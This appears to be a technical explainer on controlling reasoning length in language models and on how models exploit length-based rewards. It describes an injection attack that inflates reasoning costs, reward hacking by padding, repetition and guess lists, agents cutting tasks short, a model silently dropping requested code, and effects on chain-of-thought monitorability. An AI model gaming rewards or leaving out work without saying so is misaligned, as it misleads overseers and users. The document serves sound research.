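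The software running the model shortens the reasoning by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker once a limit is reached. The model then answers from what it has worked out so far. The software lengthens the reasoning by blocking the marker and adding the word "Wait" in its place. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After the software added "Wait", the model counted again and found three.

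Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1-32B from an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, using 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. Budget forcing raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 (only two more correct answers out of 30), from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA and from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH500. The gains flattened by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

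One reason the gains might run out is that a "Wait" can also spoil right answers. Suppose each one corrects 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 55%, then 58.5%, then 61%, but it can never pass 66.7%, where the corrections and the new mistakes balance. A model that starts at 80% falls to 76% after the first "Wait".

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues that cutting reasoning short accounts for most or all of s1's apparent improvement with length. If a model normally reasons for 7,000 tokens, its accuracy will usually rise as the cutoff moves from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000, but that only shows how much accuracy is lost by stopping early. Adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results, with accuracy rising after the fourth one and falling after the fifth.

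Extending the reasoning may help even less after training with a tight limit. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with a fixed budget of 4,000 tokens. The researchers removed the model's final answer, added "Wait" and had it continue. The model then used more tokens, but this didn't restore the usual gain in accuracy from a larger budget. The result fits the "length overfitting" that Moonshot reported in models trained under rigid budgets.

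### Qwen3's thinking budget

Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in 2025, turned the part of budget forcing that ends reasoning early into an ordinary setting. When the reasoning reaches the user's limit, the software inserts a sentence stating that time is limited and the model has to give its solution now, followed by the end-of-reasoning marker. The model then answers using its partial reasoning.

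Alibaba's researchers trained Qwen3 to answer both with and without reasoning, and found that it could also answer from incomplete reasoning, which they hadn't specifically trained it to do. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows the largest model's scores rising smoothly with the thinking budget on four benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. As with s1, these scores come from stopping the model early, so they don't show whether it would benefit from reasoning for longer than it normally does.

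A thinking budget limits only the reasoning and leaves room for the answer. A cap on the whole output is riskier because the reasoning can use all of it. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) measured this with Qwen3-8B on 200 grade-school mathematics problems:

| Cap on total output | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 tokens | 54.5% | 2.0% |
| 256 tokens | 89.0% | 22.0% |
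| 512 tokens | 94.0% | 66.5% |

At the 512-token cap, responses without reasoning averaged 145 tokens and nearly all finished, while fewer than half of those with reasoning finished. Turning reasoning off was therefore much better on easy problems with a tight cap.

*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) compared a plain cap of 512 tokens with a rule that ended the reasoning after 512 tokens and allowed 1,500 more for the answer. For Qwen3-14B, the second rule lowered the share of truncated responses by 53 to 97 percentage points on three tasks. Some of that improvement may come from the larger total allowance, since the second rule also raised it from 512 tokens to 2,012.

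### What the main developers offer

Anthropic's *Effort*, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking* document the settings that developers could use in late 2026. Across these companies and Qwen3, there are four main kinds of control:

| Control | Example | What happens at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on total output | Anthropic's `max_tokens` | The response stops, even in the middle of a sentence |
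| Cap on reasoning | Qwen3's thinking budget | The reasoning stops and the model answers |
| Visible budget | Anthropic's task budgets | The model should wrap up, but nothing forces it to |
| Effort level | OpenAI's `reasoning.effort` | There is no fixed limit to reach |

Anthropic's `max_tokens` limit covers both the reasoning and the reply, even if the user never sees the reasoning. The response also stops if the context window, the total text a model can work with at once, fills up first. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a different stop reason for that case.

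OpenAI's cap can leave a user without an answer. A developer's forum post, *Responses API* (2026), reports requests in which the model reached the cap while still reasoning. The system marked the response as incomplete and returned no answer, although the model had used output tokens. Google returns only the final output by default, so its users may not see how their tokens were used either.

Anthropic and Google have both moved away from asking developers for an exact number of reasoning tokens. Some older Claude models accept a thinking budget, but Claude Fable 5 doesn't. Google's Gemini 2.5 models also accept a budget, which for Gemini 2.5 Pro can be 128 to 32,768 tokens, according to *Gemini.Validation.ThinkingConfig*, the documentation for an unofficial software library called GeminiEx. Google treats the budget as guidance, so the model may use more or fewer tokens. For Gemini 3, developers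 choose a level instead, such as "low" or "high", and a request that sets both a level and a budget returns an error.

Anthropic's current models have up to five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude may skip reasoning on a simple question but still reason about a hard one. At high effort, it almost always reasons, and max puts no constraint on the depth of its reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. OpenAI similarly describes its setting as guidance on how much to think, and the available values range from "none" to "max" depending on the model.

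The same effort level can produce different amounts of reasoning on different models, as it does on Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. The default also changed from high on Claude Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5, so a developer who upgrades without choosing a level gets a lower one than before. Lowering the effort level doesn't reliably shorten the final reply. On Claude Fable 5.2, effort barely changes the reply's length, and Anthropic recommends asking for a shorter reply in the prompt.

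### How much a larger budget helps

*Sanzaru* (2026) provides a recent comparison of scores at different budgets. In this test, teams of AI agents with unequal information have to communicate and take the right actions on a simulated bomb. The researchers ran Qwen-3.8-Flash on the same 216 games with three settings:

| Reasoning | Games won | Games in which the team never acted |
| --- | --- | --- |
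| Off | 20.4% | 71 |
| Up to 4,096 tokens | 30.6% | 36 |
| No cap | 59.7% | 51 |

The 4,096-token budget achieved only about a quarter of the gain from unlimited reasoning. Compared with no reasoning, it cut the number of games that ran out of time from 75 to 41, but losses from wrong actions rose from 97 to 109. Removing the cap helped most on the games where the bomb changed and the team had to get several actions right. The success rate on those games was 8.3% without reasoning and 50.0% with no cap. But with no cap, more teams failed to act at all than with the 4,096-token budget.

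Returns can diminish much earlier on other tests, as they did for Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index. Anthropic recommends starting at high effort with Fable 5.2, because that level already gives most of the gain and higher levels give uneven results. It also warns that Claude Opus 4.7 can overthink some tasks at max effort. These recommendations are only a starting point, and developers still need to test several levels on their own work.

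Comparing effort levels is also less precise than comparing token caps. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning affects the way models interpret "some" and "or", stopped Qwen3's reasoning at limits from 64 to 2,048 tokens, which changed only the amount of reasoning. Changing the effort level of OpenAI's gpt-oss model also changed the instructions in its prompt, so the researchers didn't treat differences between levels as clear evidence of the effect of more reasoning.

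### Reasoning that doesn't end

A hard cap also stops responses that would otherwise fill the context window. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the software company JetBrains, describes this problem in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B. On a non-trivial share of prompts, these models never wrote the marker that ends their reasoning. Testing them without a cap took a lot of compute and gave scores close to zero, so the researchers forced every reasoning model to answer after 32,000 tokens. They suspect that the smallest Qwen models had too little reinforcement learning on their own responses, since larger ones stopped much more reliably.

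Often the model is repeating the same text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open models on AIME problems and found that all looped at low temperature. Temperature sets how randomly the model picks each token, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family, and models trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning looped far more than the larger model did. Most models also looped more on harder problems.

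The proposed explanation is that a useful next step can be harder to learn than one that leads back to where the model started. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability to checking its last calculation again and 14% to each of five steps that would make progress. If it samples from these probabilities, it makes progress 70% of the time. At a temperature of zero, it always checks again. It may then face almost the same choice and check once more.

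Raising the temperature therefore reduces looping, but the model still hasn't learned which step to take. Its reasoning can still be much longer than necessary even when the model no longer repeats itself exactly.

Even rare loops can be expensive. Suppose 2% of responses loop until they reach a cap of 128,000 tokens, and the rest average 2,000. The loops then account for 57% of tokens. Lowering the cap to 32,000 would cut total use by 42%, provided that no useful response needed more than that. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, the maximum cost of a looping response would fall from $6.40 to $1.60.

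### Text that provokes excessive reasoning

Attackers can also cause excessive reasoning. *OverThink* (2025) studies attacks on applications that read untrusted material, such as web pages. The attacker adds text there that makes a reasoning model use many more tokens while still giving the expected answer. The user may notice nothing wrong, but the application's operator pays for the extra tokens.

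Attacks increased reasoning tokens by up to 46 times on SQuAD (reading-comprehension questions), 27 times on FreshQA (questions about current facts) and 12 times on MuSR (reasoning problems based on stories). In early tests on coding agents, the increase was up to 12.7 times. These are maximums, so a typical attack may have a smaller effect.

At GPT-6 Astra's price, a question that normally takes 500 reasoning tokens costs 2.5 cents. With 46 times as many tokens, it costs $1.15. Limiting reasoning to 4,000 tokens would cap its cost at 20 cents, but the limit doesn't detect the attack, and the model may have to answer before it has dealt with the user's question. The defences tested in *OverThink*, which included filtering and rewording the untrusted text, were largely ineffective.

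### Budgets for agents

An agent may make hundreds of requests to a model during one task, reading files, running programs or searching the web between them. A cap on each response does little to limit the total output. With a cap of 128,000 tokens, for example, ten requests could still produce 1.28 million.

Effort settings affect an agent's actions as well as its reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, they influence how many files Claude reads, how much it checks and how far it continues before asking the user. Low effort saves tokens partly by leaving work out. In long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 at its lowest effort setting is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early.

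Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token budget for a whole task. The developer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens, and the system shows the model a running countdown. The count includes the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and replies. When an application resends the earlier conversation with each request, the repeated text isn't counted again.

In Anthropic's example, an agent has 100,000 tokens to check software for security problems. It uses 5,000 on reasoning and its first tool call, which leaves 95,000. The tool returns 2,800 tokens and the agent writes another 4,000, leaving 88,200. A second tool result of 1,200 tokens and a final report of 6,000 leave 81,000.

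This budget is advisory, and Claude may exceed it when stopping partway through an action would be more disruptive than finishing. A developer can add `max_tokens` as a hard limit, but it applies to each request separately. To strictly limit the whole task, the developer's own software would also have to count the tokens and stop sending requests.

A visible budget can also make an agent do too little. In the June 2026 version of *Task budgets*, Anthropic warned that Claude might refuse a task, greatly reduce its scope or stop with a partial result if the budget was clearly too small. Claude could also finish earlier than it needed to if an application sent the full history each time and also subtracted the tokens already used from the remaining budget, because the countdown then fell too quickly. Anthropic recommended measuring how many tokens tasks use without a budget and starting with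 a budget near the 99th percentile, the amount that only one task in a hundred exceeds.

### An agent that finished early

Agents can react to a limit even when nobody has set a task budget. Cognition noticed this when it switched its coding agent, Devin, to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Cognition, 2025) reports that the model began to summarise its progress and finish tasks as it neared the end of its context window. Sometimes it took shortcuts or left work incomplete even when it had plenty of space remaining. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

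The model also consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and it gave very precise figures for these wrong estimates. It wrote longer summaries when the context window was shorter, and occasionally used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem.

Instructions to keep working helped only when Cognition put them at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. Cognition got better results by using a version of the model with a context window of one million tokens and capping it at 200,000. The model then behaved normally.

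This probably worked because of the figures the model received. Anthropic says it gives Sonnet 4.5 the size of its context window at the start of a conversation and updates the remaining space after each tool call. After 150,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window has 50,000 left, while a million-token window has 850,000. It is less clear why a model that receives exact counts would underestimate them. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 to use this information to keep working until the end of a task, so the early finishing was the opposite of what the company intended.

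Cognition gave no figures for how often the problem occurred, but Anthropic later saw it too. In a post on agents that build applications over several hours, the company reports that compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary, was not enough to stop Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early. The engineers had to clear the context completely and start a new agent with notes from the previous one. This solved the problem but added complexity, tokens and delay.

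Claude Opus 4.5 mostly stopped showing the behaviour, so the engineers removed the resets and relied on compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites the episode as an example of how software built around one model's weakness can become outdated when the next model arrives.

The behaviour didn't disappear completely. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests starting a new session or cuts its work short, most often when the software shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide such counts where possible, or to add a message that ample context is left. That message needs to be true, since the model will still stop if the context window fills up.

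This advice is in some tension with Anthropic's task budgets, which show the same model a countdown, but the two countdowns have different purposes. A task budget is meant to make the agent finish within a set number of tokens. The space left in a context window is a poor guide to how much work a task needs, especially if the software can summarise old messages to free up room.

Showing an agent its budget can help when the limit is real. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) tested this with web-search agents that had a fixed number of tool calls. Allowing more calls did little to improve results by itself, because the agents didn't adjust their search to the larger budget. The researchers then added a Budget Tracker, which shows the agent before each step how many calls it has used and has left for each tool. The tracker also gives brief advice at the start on how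 to search with a large or small budget. With it, agents made better use of additional calls without extra training. The advice may account for some of the improvement, so this comparison doesn't show how much the count alone would help.

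## Padding, repetition and lists: how models exploit rewards that depend on length

A reward that depends on length can teach a model to write text of the rewarded length without the reasoning it was supposed to contain. The model may instead repeat sentences, add blank lines, lengthen its final answer or list many guesses. In one of the best-documented cases, the reward favoured longer responses only when they were wrong.

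### The cosine reward

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop reasoning from growing out of control. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to reason at length by having it imitate another model, then trained it on 7,500 competition mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Responses lengthened until they hit the token limit, and accuracy fell to near zero.

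Their replacement, the cosine reward, follows three rules. A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, unless it hits the token limit. Among correct answers, shorter ones earn more. Among wrong answers, longer ones earn more, which is meant to encourage the model to keep thinking when it is unlikely to be right. The formula is

reward = r_L + ½ · (r₀ − r_L) · (1 + cos(π · length / maximum length))

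where r₀ is the reward at a length of zero and r_L is the reward as the length approaches the maximum. In the main experiments, the reward for a correct answer fell from 2 to 1 as length increased, and the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0. A response that reached the limit of 14,336 tokens got −10.

| Tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Average if half the answers are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
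| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 | −3.34 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 | −1.75 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 | −0.16 |
| 14,336 (limit) | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A model with no chance of solving a problem can raise its reward from −8.54 to −1.46 by adding 7,168 tokens of any text, as long as it stops before the limit. Over the whole range of lengths, extra text lowers the reward for a correct answer by 1 point and raises the reward for a wrong answer by 10. Padding therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 10/11, or about 91%. This fits what Yeo and colleagues saw in training, where the reward increased length more when accuracy was low.

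Responses became far longer when longer correct answers earned more. They also got longer when the reward for a correct answer was low relative to the penalty for a wrong one, which Yeo and colleagues interpret as learned risk aversion. At 7,168 tokens, for example, a wrong answer loses 5 points. If a correct one earns 1.5, giving an answer has a positive expected reward only when the model is at least 77% likely to be right. If a correct one earns 9.5, the figure is 34%. The 91% threshold for padding is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference in length.

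### Repetition on hard problems

The cosine reward made training more stable and improved test results. But with enough training, the model began to lengthen its responses to hard problems by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also tried new approaches less often, judging by a rough measure Yeo and colleagues used, the number of times it wrote "alternatively,".

Their remedy was an n-gram penalty, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The program looks for any run of 40 tokens that has already occurred in the response and gives each token in the repeat a reward of −0.05. If a response contains the same 100-token paragraph twice, the second copy gets a total penalty of −5.

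Yeo and colleagues compared two runs from the same Llama model, both using the cosine reward, one with the n-gram penalty and one without. The run with the penalty produced shorter reasoning and did better on the tests. The penalty seems to have removed some of the padding, since replacing repetition with an equal amount of new filler would not have shortened the reasoning.

The penalty worked better when applied to the repeated tokens than when deducted once from the whole response. A single deduction discourages the sound steps at the start of a solution as well as the loop that follows. Penalizing particular tokens can be more precise, but only if the effect on earlier tokens fades with distance. In PPO, the training method used here, the update for each token depends on the rewards that come after it, and each reward is multiplied by a discount factor once for every token in between.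 With a factor of 0.99, a penalty counts at 37% of its full size for a token 100 places earlier and at almost nothing for one 1,000 places earlier.

The same discount factor would be harmful for the correctness reward, which arrives only at the end, because the early steps of a long solution would get almost no credit. Yeo and colleagues therefore gave the two rewards separate discount factors and tested several combinations. The table gives accuracy in percent:

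| Correctness discount | Repetition discount | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

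Discounting the correctness reward clearly hurt the model. With a discount factor of 0.99, it finished below its starting accuracy on every test and dropped approaches as soon as they failed to produce an answer. Discounting the repetition penalty helped, but the effect was smaller. A factor of 0.999 beat no discount on three of the four tests, while 0.99 did so on only one. Concentrating the penalty on tokens near the repetition seems worthwhile, but these results don't establish how close those tokens should be.

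### Blank lines and unfinished responses

In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained small models that work with images to answer questions about charts and explain their reasoning. One part of the reward was 1 if the response had between 150 and 400 tokens and 0 otherwise, whether or not the answer was right. In some cases the models reached the minimum by adding line breaks or repeating identical steps. This usually happened early in training, and a model could collapse into this behavior and never recover.

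Sinha and colleagues changed the reward in two ways. A response of 100 tokens now earned half the length reward, so a model that usually gave brief answers could lengthen them gradually. Any response with more than five consecutive line breaks earned no length reward. One useful feature of the original reward was that padding beyond 150 tokens earned nothing extra.

A reward without such a ceiling can do more damage. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, tried

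reward = correctness + length / maximum length

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Responses grew, but fewer of them finished within the limit, and accuracy fell. If a truncated response counts as wrong, it earns −1 + 1 = 0, which is the most that any wrong response can earn. On a problem the model can't solve, the best policy is therefore never to finish. The cosine reward closes this loophole with its penalty of −10 at the limit.

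Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding words associated with careful reasoning, such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively". They capped the reward at 20 such words, which limited how much a model could gain by padding its text with them. Of the five methods they tried for encouraging longer reasoning, only this one did not noticeably hurt performance as responses grew.

### Growth in the answer instead of the reasoning

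A reward can also lengthen a model's answers when its designers meant to develop the model's reasoning. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 base models on a mixture of mathematics, science and general requests such as writing tasks. They hoped that reasoning learned on problems with checkable answers would carry over to the general requests. A reward model scored the responses to those requests, and reward models tend to favour long answers. On these requests, the 8-billion-parameter model's answers grew quickly while its thinking stayed about the same length.

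To counter this, Zeng and colleagues penalised the difference d between the number of tokens in the answer and the number in the thinking. The first penalty, modelled on DAPO's soft overlong punishment, is:

- 0, if d is at most 512
- (512 − d) / 1,536, if d is between 512 and 2,048
- −1, if d is above 2,048

A second penalty applies only to the answer. It is zero for answers of up to 1,024 tokens, −0.00025 times the answer's total length in tokens for answers of up to 4,096 tokens, and −1 for longer answers. The total reward includes twice the sum of the two penalties.

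Suppose a response has 300 tokens of thinking and a 1,580-token answer. The difference is 1,280 tokens, so the first penalty is −0.5. The second is −0.395, and together they lower the reward by 1.79. Cutting the answer to 812 tokens would remove both penalties. But the model could also leave the answer alone and add 768 tokens to its thinking, useful or not, which would remove the first penalty and raise the reward by 1.

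With the penalties, thinking and answers grew together, and answers stayed shorter than they did without the penalties. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more deliberate reasoning, but the comparison covered only lengths, and filler in the thinking section would produce the same curves. In another run, on general requests alone, both parts grew sharply after about 50 steps, and the researchers stopped the run at around step 150. They don't make clear whether the penalties were on in that run. If the penalties were on, the model had learned to pad both parts at once. Adding the mathematics and science problems made growth steadier, perhaps because the thinking on those problems had to lead to a correct answer.

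### Lists of guesses

When a task asks for a list, a reward that counts correct items may not penalize wrong ones. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a video. The model learned to give long lists because the metric used as a reward ignores synonyms. Repeating an emotion in other words did not lower the score, and each new word was another chance to match the human labels.

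Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a penalty factor whenever the model's list was longer than the human one. They tried three formulas, where n is the number of words the model gives and m is the number in the human list. The table shows the factors for m = 4:

| Words given (n) | 1 / (n − m + 1) | m / n | log m / log n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
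| 16 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

All three formulas stopped the overlong lists and lowered the model's score only slightly, from 68.4 without a penalty to 67.6, 67.8 and 68.1 in the order shown. We'd expect a small drop even if the model understood emotions just as well, because the test used the same metric that had rewarded the extra guesses. The first formula also made the reward deteriorate during training, so Lian and colleagues prefer the other two. The logarithmic formula is otherwise the gentlest in the table, but it becomes the harshest when the human list has only one word, because log m is then zero and a list of two or more words earns nothing.

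*Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) reports the same behaviour on medical questions. One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give a single short answer, but the reward checked only whether the correct text appeared anywhere in it. The model often gave several answers instead of one. An AI judge instructed to penalise this marked 25.2% of its responses correct, down from 43.2% before training.

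In other experiments, models were trained to give a ranked list of possible answers. One reward was 1 if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the list. Another was 1/r, where r is the position of the correct answer. The second reward favours putting the best guess first, but it still doesn't discourage adding guesses at the end, because a correct answer in tenth place earns 0.1 and leaving it out earns nothing. The average list grew from 2.4 items before training to 5.9 with the first reward and 17.0 with the second.

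Four other starting models averaged more than 700 items after training with these rewards. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suspect that the models were repeating items at the end of the list and failing to stop, so exploitation may not be the whole explanation. Even before this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 186 items when the prompt told it to reason first. A model that had already been trained on multiple-choice questions did not develop such long lists.

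The lists became shorter without a length penalty when an AI judge replaced exact matching. The judge decided whether an item meant the same as the correct answer. Lists averaged 4.5 items instead of 17 and contained the correct answer about as often (60.9% of the time, compared with 61.6%). They may have become shorter because the model no longer had a reason to list several names for one condition. But when the judge had a simpler prompt, the model learned to exploit it by writing vague or grouped answers, and its score for ranking the correct answer fell from 48.7% to 26.2%.

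### Explanations that almost disappeared

Text can also shrink to almost nothing when the reward has no length term. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at Meta that decides whether content breaks a policy and explains why. When the reward depended only on the final label, explanations fell from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Many became nearly empty statements followed by "true" or "false".

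The model got no reward for the explanation, so training did not encourage it to keep one, but this doesn't explain why the explanation got shorter rather than drifting in either direction. GRPO's averaging, which favours short correct responses, may be part of the cause, since with only two possible labels a model can be right often enough for this effect to matter. Meta's researchers had also dropped the KL term, which might otherwise have limited the change.

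The shorter explanations looked more accurate than they were. If each factual statement has a 10% chance of being wrong, an explanation with ten statements contains an error 65% of the time, and one with two statements 19% of the time. Liu and colleagues found that the measured rate of factual errors fell during training mainly because the model made fewer statements. They recommend also rewarding the quality of the reasoning, as scored by an AI judge against a set of criteria.

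### What decides the direction

Where models exploit a length term depends largely on whether it applies to right answers, wrong answers or both. The cosine reward increased with length for wrong answers far more than it decreased for correct ones, so the padding appeared on hard problems. If every wrong answer had earned the same reward regardless of length, padding would have gained nothing on those problems. Chart-RVR's length reward applied to both right and wrong answers, so a model could earn it by padding its answer to even an easy question.

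The kind of extra text a model adds depends on what the reward counts. A model can raise a token count with blank lines, but to raise a count of correct items it has to add guesses that might be right. This makes the list cases somewhat less wasteful, since a longer list can contain a correct answer that a shorter one missed, although the reader still has to find it.

Length also depends on which part of the output earns the reward. In Zeng and colleagues' work, the model's answers grew because longer answers tended to score better, and their first penalty then gave the model a reason to lengthen its thinking. At Meta, the reward depended only on the label, and the explanation shrank.

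These three factors don't predict every case. Yeo and colleagues' first reward also depended only on the final answer, yet reasoning grew until it hit the limit. Their model had learned from long solutions to difficult mathematics problems, while Meta's was choosing between two labels. When the reward doesn't depend on length, the starting model, the task and the training loss seem to determine whether reasoning gets longer or shorter.

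### Do repetition filters solve the problem?

In Yeo and colleagues' experiment, the n-gram penalty shortened responses and improved test results, but the reward still favored longer wrong answers. A wrong answer of 10,752 tokens received about 7 points more than one of 3,584, provided the extra text didn't repeat any run of 40 tokens. A model could still avoid the penalty by rewording each repeat or changing a number in every cycle. Yeo and colleagues also found that the repetition penalty had to be stronger when accuracy was lower, and they suggest adjusting it during training.

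A stronger filter would catch more legitimate repetition. The solution to a long problem may need to repeat an equation or condition exactly. At −0.05 per token, copying a 60-token passage subtracts 3 points, while a correct answer adds at most 2. Filters for line breaks are safer, since good reasoning rarely needs six in a row, but they catch only one kind of filler.

Repetition can have causes other than the reward, and a filter may help against looping whatever its cause. For padding that the reward itself encourages, changing the reward makes more sense. Arora and Zanette's method, for instance, gives every wrong answer a reward of zero, regardless of length. That removes the cosine reward's extra incentive to keep trying on hard problems, but a model that can solve more of them by thinking longer can still earn the reward for correct answers.

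## Side effects of shorter reasoning: shortcuts, omissions and less predictable answers

A length penalty can change how a model behaves on other work even if its mathematics scores hold up. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) lists length penalties among the reasons to expect that reading a model's reasoning will become a less reliable way to oversee it. Researchers have looked for this effect by measuring faithfulness and monitorability. Faithfulness is how well the chain of thought reflects what the model's answer depended on. Monitorability is whether a reader of the chain of thought alone can tell that a given influence changed the answer. Researchers measure each in several ways, and some of the results conflict.

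### Skipped words and missing code

The two researchers who disagreed with Arora and Zanette about faithfulness in a forum post also looked for changes in ordinary tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 2,400 mathematics problems using Arora and Zanette's reward, which scores a correct answer lower the longer it is relative to the other correct answers. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, but they tested only one attempt per problem and could have missed a small loss.

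One task was to count the spelling mistakes in a text of 2,500 tokens that contained exactly one, "independant". Before training, the model recited and checked every word and was right in 94 of 100 attempts. After 100 training steps with the penalty coefficient α at 0.4, it was right in 84. In half of the wrong answers, it had gone through the text paragraph by paragraph, which used far fewer tokens, and reported no mistakes.

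The drop is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The researchers also compared the trained model with the original rather than with a version trained without the penalty, so some of the drop may come from training on mathematics in general.

The model decided to work paragraph by paragraph at the start of its reasoning, which suggests that the penalty affected its choice of method as well as the length of the text. When the researchers prompted the model to think step by step, it went back to checking each word. Training had changed the model's default method without removing its ability to do a full check, so a user who knows that a task needs one can still ask for it.

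The other task came from a programming benchmark. The model received a class, a unit of code that groups related functions called methods. It had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any code that used it and return the whole program. The researchers tried this with their most compressed version of Qwen3-4B, trained for 100 steps at α = 0.4 and another 60 at α = 0.6. Its success rate fell sharply on two of the programs. It wrote the new function correctly and began to copy out the class, but often stopped where the old method had been and left out everything after it.

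None of the missing methods needed changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need an edit, the model's performance recovered fully. They conclude that the model still did the essential work and skipped only the copying. That conclusion seems a little generous, because the request was for the full program, and anyone who replaced the original file with the model's output would lose working code. An AI judge that read the reasoning couldn't detect the omissions, because the model hadn't mentioned them there.

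The reward may explain why the omissions appeared in the answer. It counted answer tokens together with reasoning tokens, and the final answer to a mathematics problem is short, so training did little to teach the model that some answers have to be long.

### Shorter refusals

The same researchers gave three models 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception. An AI judge sorted the responses into full compliance, compliance with caveats, soft refusals with an explanation and terse hard refusals. Versions trained with the penalty gave more hard refusals than versions trained without it, by roughly 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 3 for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B.

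Soft refusals became rarer, while the share of requests the models complied with changed only slightly and in no consistent direction. The models were therefore about as willing to help as before, but explained their refusals less. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty similarly made the model express more confidence in its answers to ordinary questions.

On 100 real requests from chat users, the researchers found almost no difference between versions of Qwen3-4B trained with and without the penalty. An AI judge compared the replies for confident falsehoods, confused or contradictory reasoning, hostile tone and too much or too little information. This is mildly reassuring, but a fault that appears in one reply in fifty could easily be missed in a sample of 100.

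### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

To test faithfulness, the researchers used about 5,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and several kinds of hint from earlier work by Anthropic. The model answers a question, then answers it again with a hint that favours a particular option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it. The faithfulness score is the share of these switched answers in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

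The result depends on what counts as acknowledging the hint. According to the post, Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", and found that faithfulness was lower with the length penalty. The post's researchers instead had an AI judge decide whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. If a model writes that the professor favours B but that it should work the problem out for itself, and then answers B, the keyword search counts the reasoning as faithful but the judge doesn't.

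The two measures can move in opposite directions on the same set of responses. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer 100 times before length training and 100 times after it:

| What the reasoning does | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never mentions the hint | 40 | 55 |
| Mentions the hint but doesn't rely on it | 40 | 15 |
| Relies on the hint | 20 | 30 |

The share that mentions the hint falls from 60% to 45%, while the share that openly relies on it rises from 20% to 30%.

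These numbers are invented, but something like this seems to have happened. The post's researchers tested the models that Arora and Zanette had trained. When they counted mentions, their results matched the published ones within the margin of error for all but one model. Faithfulness in the same models rose with the strength of the penalty, for every kind of hint, when the researchers counted reliance instead. The two groups therefore largely agree about what the models wrote but disagree about which measure to use.

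The better measure depends on what the reader needs. A mention is enough to warn someone that a hint was present and might have mattered. But someone who wants to know why the model chose B would be misled by reasoning that mentions the professor's opinion and then claims to set it aside.

Moving the hint between the start, middle and end of the prompt also changed the faithfulness rates considerably, and the researchers had to try several positions before they could reproduce the earlier results. For most of their own tests they put it in the middle, which is common in other studies and made the models switch answers most often. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the hint has the same wording.

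Another difficulty is that the score covers only the answers that switched, and a length penalty can change which ones switch. Some answers would also have switched without any hint, because models generate text partly at random.

### Why the stricter score rose

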